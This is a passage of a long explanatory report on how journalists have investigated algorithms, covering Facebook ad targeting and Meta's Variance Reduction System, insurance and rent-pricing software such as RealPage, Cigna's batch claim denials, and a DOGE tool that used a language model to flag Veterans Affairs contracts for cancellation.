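Ami Vora, a Facebook vice president, blamed a "technical failure" and said the system had flagged millions of other ads. Both statements may be true. Facebook approved dozens of rental ads and rejected none, which is good evidence that the filter was not working on such ads. But it is little evidence about job or credit ads, or about how many real landlords were excluding anyone.

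In December 2017 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large employers, including Verizon, Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Facebook, had limited job ads on Facebook to particular age groups. One Verizon ad went to people aged 25 to 36. The reporters could see this because Facebook tells users why they are seeing an ad. Facebook defended age targeting as an accepted practice in recruitment. In 2018 ProPublica found that 15 employers, including Uber, had shown job ads to only one sex. In 2019 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law with ads that excluded women, older workers or both.

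### From lawsuits to a new delivery system

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had opened an inquiry after the first article but closed it before the retest. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook, alleging, as ProPublica reported, that landlords could still exclude mothers, disabled people and Spanish speakers. In March 2019 Facebook settled that case and several others and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. HUD, which had reopened its inquiry, charged the company with discrimination the same month.

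The 2019 settlement mostly concerned targeting, the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. This stage, called delivery, can skew the audience even when the advertiser excludes nobody. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed bodybuilding ads to an audience that was more than 80% male.

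HUD's charge also covered delivery. Facebook chose to have it heard in federal court. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022), and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty but a trivial sum for the company. The more important terms required Meta to drop a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing audience and to build what it named the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

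VRS compares two shares. The first is a group's share of an ad's impressions, meaning the number of times Facebook displays it. The second is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the ad's eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. Half the sum of the differences is the variance. If men are due 50% of an ad's impressions and get 40%, then:

variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10

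A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta moves them by adjusting the bid it makes for the advertiser in the auction for each ad slot. The auction ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on the ad, plus a quality score, so a higher bid for a given user makes the ad more likely to win.

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed that variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and the consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that the company had passed and announced plans to extend VRS to job and credit ads. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists further reviews through December 2024.

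### Does the remedy work?

Meta pays Guidehouse, which works from totals Meta supplies and runs no ads of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own ads for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Since an undeclared housing ad would break Meta's rules, they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf, colleges and insurance. They drew balanced audiences from North Carolina's voter records and spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours. They tested each of six ads on two characteristics, three times each, for a total of 36 pairs.

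In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance fell from above 10% without VRS to below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS. The result on race is less conclusive than it looks, because outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the VRS ads, so those ads look close to the baseline as long as their audiences resemble one another. The experiment does show that VRS brings ads as different as hair products and golf to nearly the same racial mix.

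VRS also cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12.02%. In four of six pairs for the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of the ad, so Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people. The voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads looked weak. The same ad's audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing, 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no declaration. That comparison rests on a single ad, but Meta has published no targets for job or credit ads that could be used to check the result.

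The settlement also has gaps. It counts impressions, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. Imana and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of 32,867 political ads, exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. They found that Meta could do this and still comply, but they have no evidence that it does. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers based on the audit, adds that VRS does not account for disability, national origin or combinations such as race with sex.

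Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. But it requires targeting by race and sex, a practice that ProPublica exposed in 2016 and that the settlement forbids housing advertisers to use. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget itself, using the estimates it already makes for VRS.

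Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting on Google with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. Google had shown the agency's ads disproportionately to users it labelled male. Splitting by sex alone would have dropped everyone whose sex Google could not infer, so they designed their split to include those people. It produced less skew than ignoring sex and cost less than finer targeting. Even a good remedy therefore seems to cost advertisers something, though probably less than VRS does.

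Federal pressure has weakened. The settlement provided for court oversight only through 27 June 2026. HUD has withdrawn its 2024 guidance on digital housing ads, and in January 2026 it proposed to rescind its rules on disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group without intent to discriminate, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). Disparate impact was one of the two legal theories behind the case against Meta, and the easier one to apply to an algorithm. Courts could still hear such claims without the rules.

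The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under local law in Washington, D.C., in 2025, alleging that the company steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, from the Washington Lawyers' Committee, reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025. The court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination, according to Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. The ruling allows the claims to proceed, but Meta may still win on the facts.

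### Asking for prices

ProPublica was already collecting outputs this way before "Machine Bias". In 2015, following up work by Harvard students, it gathered the prices that the Princeton Review quoted in different ZIP codes for the same online tutoring package for the SAT, a college entrance exam. The prices ranged from $6,600 to $8,400. When the reporters matched them to census data, they found that Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the price was higher. The company said that it set prices by region according to costs and competition, and that any effect on Asian customers was incidental. The price list cannot disprove that explanation, but it can show that customers paid different amounts for a service delivered over the internet, which few of them would have guessed.

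In 2016 the reporters followed 250 popular products on Amazon for several weeks and recorded which seller got the "buy box", the offer a shopper accepts by clicking the main button. About three-quarters of the time, Amazon gave the box to itself or to a seller that paid it for warehousing and delivery, even when other sellers offered substantially lower prices. Its comparison page also left out shipping costs when ranking those favoured offers, so they could appear cheaper than they were. Amazon replied that nine out of ten items ordered could ship free, because the buyer belonged to its Prime membership scheme or had spent enough. That is a fair answer for Prime members, but the ranking was still misleading for anyone else placing a small order.

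### Car insurance

Drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods often pay more for car insurance, and insurers say that accidents there cost more. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, set out to check this explanation. They needed data on the claims that insurers had paid in each ZIP code, so they asked regulators in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas had the data and provided it.

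ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares prices in minority ZIP codes with prices in other ZIP codes of similar risk. The reporters measured risk by dividing the liability claims paid in each ZIP code by the number of insured cars there. They took prices from commercial data on quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. They then fitted one curve of price against risk for minority ZIP codes and another for the rest, and compared the two at similar levels of risk. In risky areas, 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois quoted prices more than 10% higher, or close to it, in minority ZIP codes, as did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California.

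ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods. Insurers paid out $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in Lake View, a largely white one. Yet Geico quoted a teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. The evidence for Illinois as a whole is less clear. Within Chicago, only eight companies showed gaps above 10%. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in minority ZIP codes statewide but no more within the city. Much of the Illinois gap is therefore between Chicago and the rest of the state. ProPublica responds that a third of the state's minority ZIP codes are in Chicago, so their residents overpay either way.

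James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, argued in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017) that the comparison was unsound because it set the losses of all the drivers in a ZIP code against the price for one driver. Suppose everyone in a minority area drives 5,000 miles a year and costs $100 to insure, while everyone elsewhere drives 10,000 miles and costs $200. An insurer that charges any 10,000-mile driver $200 is treating people alike, but in the minority area that price is twice the average loss.

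The two newsrooms replied that they had compared areas with similar accident costs (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017). This answers Lynch's example, in which the two areas have different costs, but the objection still holds if the example is changed slightly. If people in the minority area drive 5,000 miles at an accident cost of 4 cents a mile, and people elsewhere drive 10,000 miles at 2 cents, both areas average $200 per driver. A 10,000-mile driver would cost $400 in the first area and $200 in the second, so an insurer could fairly charge her more in the first. The newsrooms also reported similar results for more than 40 other driver profiles, but the same objection applies to each.

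The error could also run the other way. Insurers charge drivers with poor credit more because they believe it predicts claims. If they are right, and a minority area has more of these drivers but no higher average losses, its roads must be safer than the average suggests, and a teacher with excellent credit should pay less there. Settling the question would require insurers' losses by ZIP code and type of driver, which the companies treat as trade secrets. A partial check was possible for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. Using them widened the gap at its subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. This answers the complaint that one insurer's losses may differ from the industry's, but not Lynch's main point.

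The insurers later offered their own figures. A slide deck, Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, gives 66.0% for minority neighbourhoods and 62.6% for others in Missouri, and 70.2% and 66.0% in Texas. These are presumably claims as a share of premiums, and if so, minority neighbourhoods got slightly more back for their money. This comparison is better than ProPublica's in one respect, because the premiums and claims belong to the same drivers. But it averages over companies, so an insurer that overcharges could go unnoticed, and it comes from an industry association.

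Regulators in California and Illinois rejected ProPublica's method. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked California's insurance commissioner to investigate anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *Watchdog Group Wants California to Look into Claims in ProPublica Report* (2017).

### Collecting ads and posts at scale

A reporter with one Facebook account can see only the ads shown to that account, so in 2017 ProPublica released the Political Ad Collector. This browser extension copied the ads in volunteers' feeds, identified those likely to be political, and added them to a public database along with Facebook's explanation of whom each ad targeted. More than 16,000 people installed it, and it collected over 100,000 political ads. Because the volunteers were self-selected, reporters could use the database to confirm that an ad had run but not to determine how common it was.

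In January 2019 Facebook changed its site so that the extension could no longer collect the targeting information. The company said it was protecting users from plug-ins that might expose their data. Such tools do raise privacy concerns, but these users had chosen to install this one, and Facebook's own archive of political ads did not show how the ads were targeted. Two years later Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran a similar extension.

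For an article published in January 2022, ProPublica and The Washington Post obtained Facebook posts from CounterAction, a research firm that had tracked groups on the site. They narrowed the data to about 27,000 public groups focused on US politics. The reporters used software to pick out posts likely to attack the legitimacy of Joe Biden's election, and read samples to check its accuracy. They counted at least 650,000 such posts between election day and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or about 10,000 a day. The count left out private groups and anything Facebook had already deleted, so the true number was probably higher. Meta called it absurd to suggest that the attack would not have happened without Facebook, and blamed the attackers and those who encouraged them. The count shows how much of this material Facebook left up in groups, but not that the posts caused the attack.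 Facebook had wound down a task force on political content in groups soon after the election.

By 2024 Meta's public Ad Library held political ads from every advertiser that declared them, which gave reporters another way to investigate the platform. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism used it to trace eight networks that had run more than 160,000 deceptive ads on elections and social issues from over 340 Facebook pages. Some ads used faked audio of Biden or Donald Trump to promise government money, and people who responded could end up with insurance they had not meant to buy or charges on their credit cards. Meta said its systems had already disabled a large portion of the pages, and it acted against the rest after the reporters sent them to the company. The reporters also found near-copies of ads that Meta had already removed, which suggests that Meta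 was not searching its library thoroughly.

### The Markup

Angwin and Larson left ProPublica in 2018 to found The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom devoted to this kind of testing, with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. In April 2019 its executive director, Sue Gardner, dismissed Angwin, and most of the editorial staff resigned in protest. The funders brought Angwin back that summer. Gardner and Larson left, and The Markup began publishing in February 2020.

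One of The Markup's first articles returned to car insurance. Working with Consumer Reports, The Markup examined a pricing formula that Allstate had filed in Maryland and regulators there had rejected. It found that the formula would have put the largest increases on customers who were already paying the most. The Markup also built a more robust version of the ad collector. Its Citizen Browser project paid a panel of more than 1,000 people to share what Facebook showed them, which allowed comparisons between groups of users that weren't possible with a self-selected crowd. The panel's data showed that Facebook was still recommending political groups after it had told Congress it would stop. Facebook blamed technical problems, much as it had in 2017.

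Angwin left The Markup in 2023 and started another newsroom, Proof News, which applied the same approach to chatbots. In early 2024 it put voters' questions to five AI models, and a panel that included election officials rated about half of the answers inaccurate. CalMatters, a nonprofit that covers California, took over The Markup that spring and kept the name for technology reporting.

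## Investigating algorithms through documents, code and insiders

When only a company's clients or a government's staff can use a system, ProPublica has turned to leaked records, source code, court files and people who worked on it. Reporters can buy a Facebook ad or request a car insurance quote, for example, but they can't run a stranger's claim through a health insurer's internal software. Documents, code and insiders often explain how a system works, which is rarely clear from its outputs alone. They are usually less useful for measuring the scale of what happened, because a memo or a former employee's account covers only part of it.

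### A court motion for DNA software

The COMPAS formula stayed secret, but in 2017 ProPublica got the source code of another program that prosecutors relied on. New York City's medical examiner had written the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA. The tool calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did instead. The city's laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases.

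A federal judge let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the code of a DNA analysis program but barred him from sharing it. Adams found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user. The judge lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. The laboratory that had used the program had already switched to other software for new cases, and it defended its earlier results. Anyone can now confirm from the code that the program discards data, but finding out whether this changed a verdict would require rerunning the DNA results from each case.

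### RealPage and the price of an apartment

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Outsiders can see the rent a building advertises but not the rent the software recommended. In October 2022, ProPublica investigated the software, then best known as YieldStar. It interviewed developers and former employees and read the company's marketing and its executives' remarks to investors.

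The software suggests a price for each open apartment every day. It estimates how demand responds to price, and takes into account how many units will soon come free, how full the landlord wants the building to be, and what nearby competitors charge. For competitors' rents, RealPage draws on its clients' own lease records, which show what tenants actually pay. A landlord cannot look up a particular rival's leases, but those leases help determine the price that the software recommends. Former employees said that landlords adopt as many as 90% of the recommendations.

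US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices. Maurice Stucke, a law professor and former antitrust prosecutor, told ProPublica that landlords would clearly break the law if they agreed to share information through one algorithm to stabilise prices. If they shared it without agreeing to manipulate prices, the case would be harder. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested testing such conduct by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect every competitor's confidential prices and tell each of them what to charge, software probably is not either.

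A remark by RealPage's former chief executive, Steve Winn, shows why the question matters. Winn told investors in 2017 that one large client had aimed for 97% or 98% occupancy, then used the software to run at 95% and saw revenue rise by 3% to 4%. If all of that revenue was rent, and occupancy fell from 97.5% to 95%, the average rent must have risen by about 6% to 7%:

1.03 × 97.5/95 ≈ 1.057

1.04 × 97.5/95 ≈ 1.067

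A landlord acting alone takes a risk by charging higher rent and letting some apartments sit empty, because tenants can go next door. The risk is smaller if the building next door uses the same pricing software. In one Seattle ZIP code, ten firms managed 70% of the apartments in larger buildings, and all ten used RealPage's software in at least some of their properties.

RealPage answered that it used aggregated, anonymous data and complied with the law. It said that landlords who set rents by hand often phone competitors to ask about prices, which carries a greater risk of collusion. It also said that its software gives priority to a building's own supply and demand, and lowers rents when demand drops. The argument about phone calls has some force, but a landlord who calls a competitor learns only the rent the competitor chooses to disclose, whereas RealPage had the leases. Rent software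 also did not need the leases. Donald Davidoff had built a rival program on public data, partly to avoid any suspicion of collusion, and RealPage bought it in 2017.

ProPublica had good evidence of how the software worked but much weaker evidence of how much it raised rents. The article called the effect "hard to discern" because housing was scarce anyway, but it also treated an advertised gain of 3% to 7% over the market as an admission that the software pushed rents up. The gain was a marketing claim, and a landlord could beat the market just by forecasting demand better. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that algorithmic pricing cost renters about $70 a month in apartments where it was used. That estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been under competition, which nobody can observe.

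Renters began suing within days of the article. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025, according to Holt, Phibbs and colleagues, lawyers at Hogan Lovells. The Justice Department alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information.

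The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. The software could use only the landlord's own data and public information when recommending a rent. RealPage could still train its models on other landlords' private data once the data were 12 months old, which reflects the usual one-year lease, according to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. The first rule would bring live pricing close to Davidoff's design, but under the second, rivals' past decisions could still influence today's recommendations. RealPage would pay no penalty and admit no liability, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. One critic told Common Dreams, in *'Terrible for Renters'*, that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". RealPage welcomed the clarity the deal would bring.

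The renters have done better financially. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Nashville approved their settlements in October 2026. The money comes from several dozen landlords and managers, including Greystar, the largest US property manager. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. Tenants who rented in a building licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can file claims until 29 January 2027. State and local cases have produced smaller sums, such as the $7 million reported in Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The landlords in the renters' case deny wrongdoing and the court never ruled on the claims, so four years of litigation have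 not determined whether they colluded.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, an insurer must have one of its doctors review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers regulation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patient's file. Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. The article disclosed that ProPublica's staff are among Cigna's customers.

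The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the conditions for which it will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If they do not match, the claim goes into a batch for a doctor to sign. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

An internal spreadsheet listed the number of PxDx cases each doctor handled. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate.

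Another document showed how Cigna decided what to put on the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Officials estimated that listing the test would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Cigna listed it, although the officials acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

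Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot stop anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, argued that it picks out claims Cigna already had a right to deny, and that reading every file would waste money.

Muney's argument would be stronger if the codes alone could show that a test was unnecessary. They could not in van Terheyden's case, but one reversal is not enough to tell how often the list is wrong. Neither is the spreadsheet, which has no count of the claims the system approved and so gives no denial rate. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The spreadsheet is, however, strong evidence that the doctors did not use medical judgment, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

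### EviCore's dial

PxDx is used to review treatment that patients have already received. In October 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews treatment requests in advance for Cigna and other insurers, so its denials can prevent patients from getting care.

EviCore's software estimates the chance that a reviewer would approve each request. It automatically approves requests above a set threshold, which some insiders called "the dial", and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. Suppose that 200 requests in every 1,000 score between 90% and 95%, and that reviewers would reject 7% of them. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would send those 200 to reviewers, who would deny 14 that the software would otherwise have approved, even though the medical guidelines had not changed.

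EviCore said that it used the algorithm only to speed up approvals. That is compatible with the insiders' account, because the company controls how many requests are sped up. The reporters also found that EviCore turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans. The patients and treatments in the two groups differ, so the gap cannot show how EviCore adjusted the algorithm. The reporters relied on former employees and company documents for that.

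Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed clinician, not software alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further, requiring a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgment. That targets batch signing, but a regulator would still need records like Cigna's spreadsheet to tell whether a director had actually reviewed each case.

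### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, did some of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia started on 17 March and the next day wrote an AI tool to find contracts the VA could cancel, which he labelled "munchable".

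ProPublica got the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source. Lavingia had also posted a version of the code online, and he agreed to go through it with the reporters. ProPublica published the prompts (the written instructions to the language model) with comments from experts in AI and government purchasing.

The tool worked in two passes. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it classified the contract as "munchable" or not. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, although newer OpenAI models could have taken more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

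ProPublica's analysis of the prompts found three main faults:

- **Missing text.** The opening pages of a contract rarely explain what the work is for. In one case the model marked every field "not found" and still called the contract munchable, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. It was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.
- **Vague criteria.** The prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves, without any information about what staff could do. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on both grounds. The only corrections to past errors in the prompt dealt with cases where the model had flagged too little.
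- **Wrong values.** The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. Those entries alone would add up to some $37 billion. The correct values were in public databases.

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said VA staff later corrected the values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. By his account, he handed over a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and people decided what to cut. The VA said its own experts had reviewed each decision several times.

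The code is unusually strong evidence because it shows exactly what Lavingia asked the model to do, but it doesn't show what officials did with the answers. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. A contract could be both flagged and cancelled without the tool being the reason. POGO, a watchdog group, points out that the VA had announced 585 cancellations by 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived.

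Two senators cited the story when they asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general's report came out in September 2026. Of 2,210 contract actions under review, the VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the rest (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The VA had first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

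The inspector general attributed that gap to ordinary errors rather than to the AI tool. The VA's tracking dashboard miscalculated values, and the officials who compiled the lists did not know contracting terms, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). One list included about 1,300 supply orders that had ended normally, some of them for wheelchair ramps. On 21 February, before the tool existed, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. The promised human review was therefore sometimes a weak safeguard, with or without AI.

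### Inside Facebook, WhatsApp and the data brokers

ProPublica also used internal documents to investigate how Facebook moderates posts. In June 2017 it published training slides for the company's moderators. The rules protected people attacked for characteristics such as race, sex or religion, but not for others, such as age or occupation. A group defined by two protected characteristics was protected, but a group defined by one protected and one unprotected characteristic was not, so the rules covered "white men" but not "Black children". The slides didn't show how well moderators applied the rules, so ProPublica asked readers to send in examples. That December it asked Facebook about 49 of its decisions, and the company admitted mistakes in 22. Readers had picked out posts that angered them, so the sample can't be used to estimate Facebook's overall error rate.

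In 2018 ProPublica reported with NPR that health insurers were buying personal data such as education, marital status and debts. The data company LexisNexis said it used 442 non-medical attributes to predict a person's medical costs. Insurers said they used the information to identify patients who needed help, not to set prices. The evidence came largely from companies promoting their products, so it was good evidence that the data were for sale, but the suspicion that people paid more because of them remained unproven.

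In September 2021, ProPublica used a whistleblower complaint, internal documents and interviews with moderators to report that more than 1,000 contract workers examined messages on WhatsApp, which promised that nobody outside a conversation could read them. The workers saw a message only after someone in the conversation reported it, which sent that message and the previous four to WhatsApp. Security experts objected that the article made this sound like a flaw in the encryption. Reporting a message is much like forwarding it, which any recipient can do. ProPublica changed the text and added a note that WhatsApp does not break end-to-end encryption. The facts were sound, but the critics were right about the wording. Many users, however, probably had not known that reporting a message would also send earlier ones.

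### Government plans for AI in 2026

In January 2026 ProPublica used agency records and staff interviews to report that the Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's top lawyer had told colleagues that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough".

In July 2026, Kohler and Clark (2026) reported in *FBI Has Looked at Using Questionable AI Tech to Review Signatures* that the FBI had explored using AI to check signatures from the 2020 election, citing internal communications and an agency technology specialist. The FBI had seized about 150,000 mail-in ballots from Fulton County, Georgia, and the AI would compare the signatures on the envelopes with those on other election documents. Each envelope would apparently get only one comparison signature, which experts said makes mismatches more likely because a person's signature varies.

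Small error rates matter at this scale. Software that rejected 8% of 150,000 genuine signatures would make 12,000 errors, slightly more than Trump's 11,779-vote losing margin in the state. The reporting shows that the FBI considered using the technology, but not that it did so or how accurate the software would be.

### How ProPublica uses language models

ProPublica uses the same kind of technology in its own reporting, as its managing editor Charles Ornstein explained in March 2025. Reporters used it to examine a list of more than 3,400 research grants that Senator Ted Cruz had criticised as "woke" or as Marxist propaganda. They wanted to know why each grant was on the list. In their prompt, they gave the model that background and asked for a short explanation and the passage in the grant description that supported it. They told it to leave the answer blank if the reason was unclear.

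Lavingia's prompt most needed the last instruction, because his tool gave a verdict on a contract after finding nothing about it. The requested quotation also gave reporters something they could check quickly. Staff confirmed every detail before publication and contacted the people and agencies named in the story. One grant on the list was for a device to treat severe bleeding, and its description mentioned "victims", meaning people with gunshot wounds.

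In an earlier project, ProPublica used a model to find sexual misconduct cases in disciplinary records of Utah therapists. The reporters gave the model confirmed cases as examples, and a journalist then reviewed the results. Such a review catches records that the model flagged wrongly, but finding cases it missed requires reading at least a sample of the records it didn't flag. ProPublica's rule for published work is that its journalists write the stories, newsletters and headlines themselves.
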